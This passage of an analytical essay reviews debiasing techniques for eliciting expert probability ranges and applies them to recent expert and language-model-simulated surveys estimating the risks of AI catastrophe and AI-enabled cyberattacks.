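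Neither counterfactual prompts nor bets had much effect. Students revised one or both ends of the range in only 262 of the 824 cases (32%). The rates were nearly identical for the fixed probability method (136 of 433, or 31%) and the fixed value method (126 of 391, or 32%). The paper gives these two rates as 37% and 26%, which don't match its counts. About half of the true values fell outside the students' 90% ranges, and the tactics had no overall effect on that figure. Counterfactual prompts led to significantly more revisions than bets did, but not to significantly fewer true values outside the ranges.

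The real surprise rate may have been even higher. The unusable answers included 107 in which the student's lowest value was more than three times the true value, or the highest was less than a third of it. These are all surprises by definition, and counting them would raise the rate from about 50% to about 56%, although some may have been mistakes about units.

The weak results may also have a mechanical cause. The researchers counted surprises against the 5th and 95th percentiles, but the prompts and bets were about the lowest and highest values. Suppose a student gives 20 as the lowest value and 40 as the value with a 10% chance of being too high. On a straight line between them, the 5th percentile is 30. If the student lowers the 20 to 0 and changes nothing else, the 5th percentile drops only half as far, to 20.

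The fixed value method produced slightly fewer surprises, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07) and was much smaller than in the earlier experiments. Ferretti and colleagues plausibly attribute the small difference to a range that was already too narrow when the fixed value questions began, because their students chose the lowest and highest values and the software then picked points between them. They suggest that analysts should supply the outer values instead, but acknowledge that an expert may treat those values as an anchor or a hint.

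The last step was a bet on the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. An expert who gives £40 million as the median cost of a bridge should have no preference between winning a prize if the cost is above £40 million and winning it if the cost is below. If the expert prefers one side, the analyst moves the median until the preference disappears. According to the 2015 review, most experts do have a strong preference. In Turin, students chose a side in 395 of the 824 cases (48%).

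| Method | Chose a side | Median moved towards the truth | Moved away | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 180 of 433 | 106 | 57 | 17 |
| Fixed value | 215 of 391 | 95 | 96 | 24 |

Under the fixed probability method, nearly twice as many medians moved towards the truth as away from it. Under the fixed value method, about as many moved away from the truth as towards it. Students using that method never stated a median. The researchers calculated it from their other answers, and some students may have rejected it because it wasn't what they thought. The bet can still be useful in that case because it brings the number in the model closer to what the expert believes, though it can do little to correct a mistaken belief.

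### Stretching the range

Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are overprecise because, although they know that their knowledge is limited, they don't know how to build this into a distribution. This would explain why the prompts failed.

For example, suppose an engineer is estimating how long a pump will last. Pumps of this model vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 months, and the engineer's estimate of that average is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 months. If both are normally distributed and independent, the correct standard deviation is √(10² + 20²) ≈ 22 months, and the 90% range should extend about 37 months either side of the best guess. An engineer who considers only the variation between pumps will give a range of 16 months either side, which will contain the pump's actual life about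 54% of the time. Asking "How could you be wrong?" will lead this engineer to see that the estimated average may be wrong, but it won't show how much wider to make the range.

An analyst can widen the person's range instead. Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2022) tested this in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision in the elicitation*. In two experiments with general knowledge questions, they compared hypothetical bets and counterfactual prompts with a procedure that multiplied the width of the person's initial range and then elicited the distribution again over the new one. The procedure reduced overprecision more than the bets and prompts, which were again not very effective.

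A rough calculation shows why people might need to widen their ranges a lot. If errors follow a normal curve and someone's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, the ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Widening them by 10% would raise the rate only to 54%, and doubling them would raise it to 82%. If people doubled a third of their ranges and left the rest alone, a generous assumption for the Turin students, the overall rate would be about 61%.

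Choosing the multiplier is difficult. Weather forecasters, who get feedback almost daily, are already very well calibrated, and doubling their 90% ranges would turn them into 99.9% ranges. A multiplier that suits students answering trivia questions may be wrong for a geologist. Hu and Simmons's worry about belief distributions also applies here, because people may assign some probability to the added part of the range just because it is there. That matters if the aim is to change the expert's mind, but an analyst who wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should can check the hit rate on questions with known answers and ignore the expert's reasons.

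### Prompts for what is missing

Tactics against omissions have better support. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, Bond and colleagues found in 2010 that people produced a more complete list of objectives when they saw generic categories and when the experimenters challenged them to think of more. People also come up with more options when they see one objective at a time than when they see none or all of them together. A 1997 study by Butler and Scherer found that showing people objectives led them to produce more and better options.

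These prompts probably work because people can recognize a missing objective when they think of it. Someone choosing a flat who has forgotten about noise will see that it belongs on the list as soon as it comes to mind. People don't recognize a range that is too narrow in the same way.

Anchoring may fall in between. Chapman and Johnson reduced it by asking people to think of ways the thing they were judging differed from the anchor, or of reasons that conflicted with the anchor. This resembles the counterfactual prompt, but gives people a particular number to argue against. An analyst can use this tactic only if there is an obvious anchor, such as last year's budget.

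### Motivational biases

The review blames the mixed results of scoring rules largely on their "flat maxima", meaning that experts lose little by being somewhat wrong.

The squared-error rule is a good example. If the event happens, the penalty is (1 − *r*)², where *r* is the reported probability, and if it doesn't, the penalty is *r*². For an expert who believes that the probability is *p*,

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

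Reporting *r* = *p* gives the lowest expected penalty, as intended. But if an engineer believes that a dam has a 5% chance of failing and reports 1%, the expected penalty rises only from 0.0475 to 0.0491. At €100 per point, understating the risk by a factor of five costs the engineer 16 cents on average, which is too little to deter someone whose job depends on the dam.

A logarithmic rule, whose penalty is −ln(*r*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't, penalizes misreported probabilities of rare events more heavily. The same lie raises the expected penalty by 21% instead of 3%, from about 0.199 to 0.240. It would still take a lot of money to outweigh the analyst's career concerns, and the analyst can't calculate any score until the dam fails or the forecast period ends.

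The way analysts pay the reward can also make a scoring rule less effective. In Turin, Ferretti and colleagues promised €100 to the student with the best score. A student competing against 109 others may have a better chance of winning by giving narrow ranges and hoping for luck than by giving honest ones. It isn't clear that any of the students thought this way, but the prize was a poor incentive to give wide ranges.

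Hypothetical bets may reduce motivational bias in an expert who is hopeful without realizing it, but an expert who is deliberately understating a risk can give an answer about the bet that matches the understated estimate.

Kerr (2021) responded to the review's call for experiments in a doctoral dissertation at Mississippi State University, *Testing of methods for reducing motivational bias in multi-criteria decision analysis problems*. Participants ranked universities, including their own, so the motive for bias was loyalty. Three versions of the questionnaire each used a different tactic: considering another viewpoint, analysing the data critically or justifying one's judgments. A fourth served as a control. Kerr also tested a set of questions for identifying people prone to motivational bias, and combined the results into a framework for reducing it at each step of an analysis.

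This design is useful because the experimenter knows which option each person has a reason to favour. However, loyalty to a university is a mild motive, so a tactic that works against it might fail with a contractor who stands to lose a bid. Kerr also describes cognitive biases as having validated remedies, which overstates how well the remedies for overprecision have been validated.

### Whether narrow ranges are a mistake

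Part of the trouble may be how people understand the request. Ferretti and colleagues cite Yaniv and Foster's suggestion that people give narrow ranges because listeners value precision in conversation. A builder who says that a kitchen will take "two to three weeks" may well be wrong, but nobody could plan around "between four days and a year", even though it would almost certainly be right. Some philosophers have developed this into a defence of narrow ranges. They argue that people asked for a range give a sensible guess, which trades some accuracy for informativeness, and that psychologists then mark it as if it were a statement of 90% confidence.

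A fair amount of evidence supports this. People give ranges of similar width whether they are asked for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence, which fits Budescu and Du's finding that the same people can look overprecise at one level and underprecise at another. People who gave ten 90% ranges and were then asked how many were right said about six, on average. Hu and Simmons found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the width of people's 90% ranges and their willingness to bet on their predictions. The account also explains why the fixed value method helps. "60% likely" is no more specific than "95% likely", so people gain nothing by sacrificing accuracy.

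The defence is less convincing for the Turin students, because the researchers explained how they would count surprises and asked for limits that the students were absolutely sure of. The students may have been following a habit that is useful elsewhere, which would make the error understandable, but they still didn't do what the researchers asked.

A model that treats an expert's narrow range for a leak rate as a 90% range will understate the risk, whether the expert was irrational or only trying to be informative. But the reason the range is narrow affects the choice of remedy. If experts are only trying to be informative, an analyst could ask how many of their ranges they expect to be right and, if they say six out of ten, enter them as 60% ranges. If Soll, Palley and colleagues are right that people can't make their ranges wide enough to reflect what they don't know, that question won't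 be enough, and the analyst will have to supply wider values and ask the experts for the probabilities.

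## Applying the taxonomy to expert probabilities of AI risk

People who estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from AI get almost no feedback, unlike weather forecasters. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe in the next five years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the result favours the second expert by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. A catastrophe would favour the first expert by 10 to 1.

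Analysts turn to experts because they have little other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is very little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. Controlled trials could measure how much an AI system helps an attacker, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers spying on real targets, and that a trial can only test systems that already exist. Regulators still want estimates, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what it is.

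Neither of the papers by Murray and colleagues lists the 2015 review in its references, and the review is also missing from the main reference list of the large Delphi study discussed below. Matching these studies to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's categories is therefore an outside interpretation.

### A panel of nine

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published its cyber-risk study in December 2025. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to answer questions about ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts imagined that criminals had full use of an AI system that could barely complete a particular hacking task. They then estimated ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of breaking in and the cost of an attack. Doing this for five tasks of increasing difficulty would have required 50 estimates per expert, but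 the team reduced the work by skipping probabilities that were already 85% or more without AI.

For each estimate, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. They answered alone, met online for a discussion run by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and then answered alone again.

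Asking experts to state their confidence in a range is meant to reduce overprecision. An expert who gives a narrow range can say they are only 60% sure of it, and the model then treats it as a 60% range. But the experts still choose the values, which the fixed value method would avoid.

The four numbers also capture extreme losses poorly. Suppose 99 attacks out of 100 cost $100,000 each and the last costs $50 million. The average is $599,000, about six times the typical cost, and an expert who thinks about typical attacks will miss most of it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling the extremes separately.

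Answering alone first keeps the experts from anchoring on each other. However, they all saw the same baseline, an estimate of each factor in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. Providing a baseline is sensible because it guards against base-rate neglect, but it is also an anchor. One expert apparently failed to take it into account and gave a figure a third as large. Murray and colleagues worry more about anchoring in the experts who reviewed the finished baselines. In a small test reported in their companion paper, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who caught false figures only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight.

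The discussion could bring up things that individuals had left out, or show that two people had understood a question differently. It could also polarize the group and introduce new anchors for the second round. No step dealt with motives directly. Murray and colleagues hope to limit personal biases by combining several experts' judgments, which works only for biases that the experts don't share.

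The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of this difference is probably arithmetic, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, but one expert can easily expect ten times as many attackers as another. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people who respect their colleagues' judgment perhaps should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. They suggest that some experts adjusted their ranges appropriately and that others may have been systematically over- or underconfident. However, the measure is flawed because it ignores the confidence attached to each range. Under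 a normal curve, a 90% range is about twice as wide as a 60% range for the same belief, so an expert who switched from a 60% range to a 90% range would seem less sure without having changed their mind. The researchers also say that all nine experts could be far from the truth, so being close to the group doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Simulated experts

The human panel covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios. For the others, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists based on descriptions of them. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups answered, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

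The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did and expressed less uncertainty, especially about very capable AI. The human experts left more room for extreme outcomes as the imagined AI became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. One model played all five roles, so the simulated experts may well share the same blind spots, and their agreement shouldn't be very reassuring.

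Narrow ranges can change the estimated risk as well as its uncertainty. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose average is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attacks has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 99 (these figures are invented). The mean is about 23. If a simulated expert thinks that AI makes no difference, but keeps 10 as the most likely value and gives a narrower range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10, and AI seems to have prevented more than half of the attacks.

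Something like this happened in the study for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies, where the calculated risk was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to replace lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones.

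Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one result at a time from three hacking benchmarks and asked panels of language models to estimate it from the rest. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models they tested, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values and average errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points. The models' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. Newer language models may do better, but harm from AI is harder to estimate than a missing benchmark score because there are no neighbouring scores to work from.

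The same researchers reran SaferAI's ransomware questions and found a systematic gap between the human and simulated panels. They read the stated reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguous question, and clearer wording produced consistent estimates. Repeating the exercise is easy with simulated experts, but a human panel that misreads a question may never meet again.

### Twenty-four risks on one form

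*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

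These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that governments and organizations take no new precautions:

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The experts' mean probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even assuming that governments and organizations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", it was at least 5% for every risk. The researchers' confidence intervals (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities) describe how much the mean might change with a different sample of experts, not how accurate the experts are.

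The form could have produced some of this. An even split over five levels gives each one 20%. If answers were pulled 30% of the way towards an even split, as in the pump example, an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would still give it 6%. A moderate equalizing bias could therefore produce "at least 5% for all 24 risks" even if no expert believed it.

That doesn't show that equalizing affected the averages, and it can't explain why they differed between risks or why the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% when experts imagined precautions. A worried minority could also produce a mean of 5% without anyone spreading their points evenly, for example if one expert in ten says 50% and the rest say zero. Saeri and colleagues report that experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

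The data are public, so anyone can look for experts who gave similar splits to very different risks. But an even split might be what an expert believes. A better test would randomly give experts different forms for the same risk. If they really believe that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, a 30% pull would produce these answers:

| Form | Share of the levels that are catastrophic | Stated probability of catastrophe |
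|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 1 of 2 | 16.4% |
| The study's five levels | 1 of 5 | 7.4% |
| The same form, with catastrophe split into three levels | 3 of 7 | 14.3% |

If the answers are about the same on every form, equalizing isn't the problem.

Equalizing applies to the levels of harm, not the list of 24 risks, because the risks don't share a fixed total. The long list is more likely to cause scaling effects. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, an average of about eight each, and someone filling in the same five boxes eight times may fall into a pattern. The five most severe risks all had a mean severity between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. These risks could be similarly severe, or the experts could share a habit of staying near the middle. To test this, researchers could have some experts rate a single risk and others rate many in random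 order, then compare ratings of the same risk.

The levels leave a gap. "Severe", the fourth of five, covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. Saeri and colleagues raised the "catastrophic" threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who responds more to a level's position on the scale than to its definition will give much the same answer with either threshold.

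There is also no estimate of the chance that at least one of the 18 risks causes a catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing one, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and some overlap by definition. For example, an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Asking the same experts for the chance of *any* AI catastrophe would show whether their overall estimate is consistent with their separate ones.

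In the second and third rounds, experts saw the group's answers and comments, with their own previous answers already filled in. This saved time but gave them two anchors, the group's answers and their own. Leaving the answer boxes blank for a random half of the experts would show how much the prefilled answers influenced them.

### Wording effects in earlier surveys

Earlier survey results are a good reason to run such tests. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, used the fixed probability method with some of them, asking when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 40 years. It used the fixed value method with others, asking for the probability that this would happen within 40 years. Their median answer was 30%, but it would have been about 50% if the two groups' answers had been consistent.

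The description of the event matters even more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to defend. The word "occupation" may bring to mind obstacles that "task" doesn't, in which case the gap would be an example of availability or omission.

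The largest effect comes from research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. When members of the public gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, but the rare events could have pulled answers down, so neither figure is clearly what the public believes. The tournament also showed participants earlier forecasts, which could have been anchors or useful information. There was no comparison group that didn't see the forecasts, so one can't tell which they were.

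Surveys can differ because they define a catastrophe differently, not only because of bias. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But one of those tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths.

### Motives

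People at AI companies may want the risks to be small, since large risks could lead to regulation and lost sales. People who work on AI risk may lean towards caution, and their funding or reputation may depend on others taking the risk seriously. These motives may or may not distort their estimates.

Neither SaferAI nor Saeri and colleagues measured such an effect. Of the 227 experts in the Delphi study who gave their type of organization, only nine worked at a frontier AI company, too few for a useful comparison on each risk. Even a clear difference between the answers of people with different employers would be weak evidence of the effect, because people choose where to work partly by what they already believe.

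In the persuasion tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The gap could come from differences in knowledge, forecasting skill or motive, or from who signed up. Saeri and colleagues raise the last possibility about their own panel. Worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, which would raise the average even if everyone reported their beliefs accurately.

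A small shared motivational bias, if one exists, could greatly distort the result of a model like SaferAI's, which multiplies its factors. Overstating each of ten factors by 10% makes the product about 2.6 times too high, and understating each by 10% cuts it to about a third of its correct value. An experiment could test whether people's roles bias their estimates by randomly assigning them to prepare a case for a developer or for a safety regulator, then asking them privately for their own estimates. Because the roles were assigned at random, a gap between the groups would be an effect of the role.

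### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argued in May 2026 that analysts need not ask experts for probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe one alternative, in which Rodriguez and colleagues estimate what each step of a cyberattack costs the attacker and how far AI reduces that cost. A hacker probably has a better idea of how many days it takes to write a piece of malware than of the probability that a criminal gang will succeed, and someone can check the answer by timing the work. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk and "cost" mixes money, time and knowledge, which are hard to add up.

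An analyst can also start from the decision. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 1%. The experts then only have to say whether the chance is above or below 1%. This avoids some false precision, but the experts are still judging a probability, and the 1% may act as an anchor.

The objection is strong because calibrated estimates are so hard to get. Jackson, Lohn and colleagues list this difficulty among the obstacles to modelling AI risk with networks of linked probabilities, but they still want quantitative models combined with independent evaluation.

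Murray and colleagues defend numbers differently, arguing that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Suppose two experts both say that AI will make ransomware "significantly" worse. One expects three times as many attackers with the same success rate, and the other expects the same attackers to succeed three times as often. They predict the same number of successful attacks, but the first should want more policing and the second better-defended computers. They would see this disagreement if they published their numbers instead of saying "significantly".

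This defence holds even if the numbers are inaccurate, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. But it works only if readers treat the numbers as positions in an argument. A published 21.5% can easily end up in the background material for the next survey, where it will anchor respondents' estimates.
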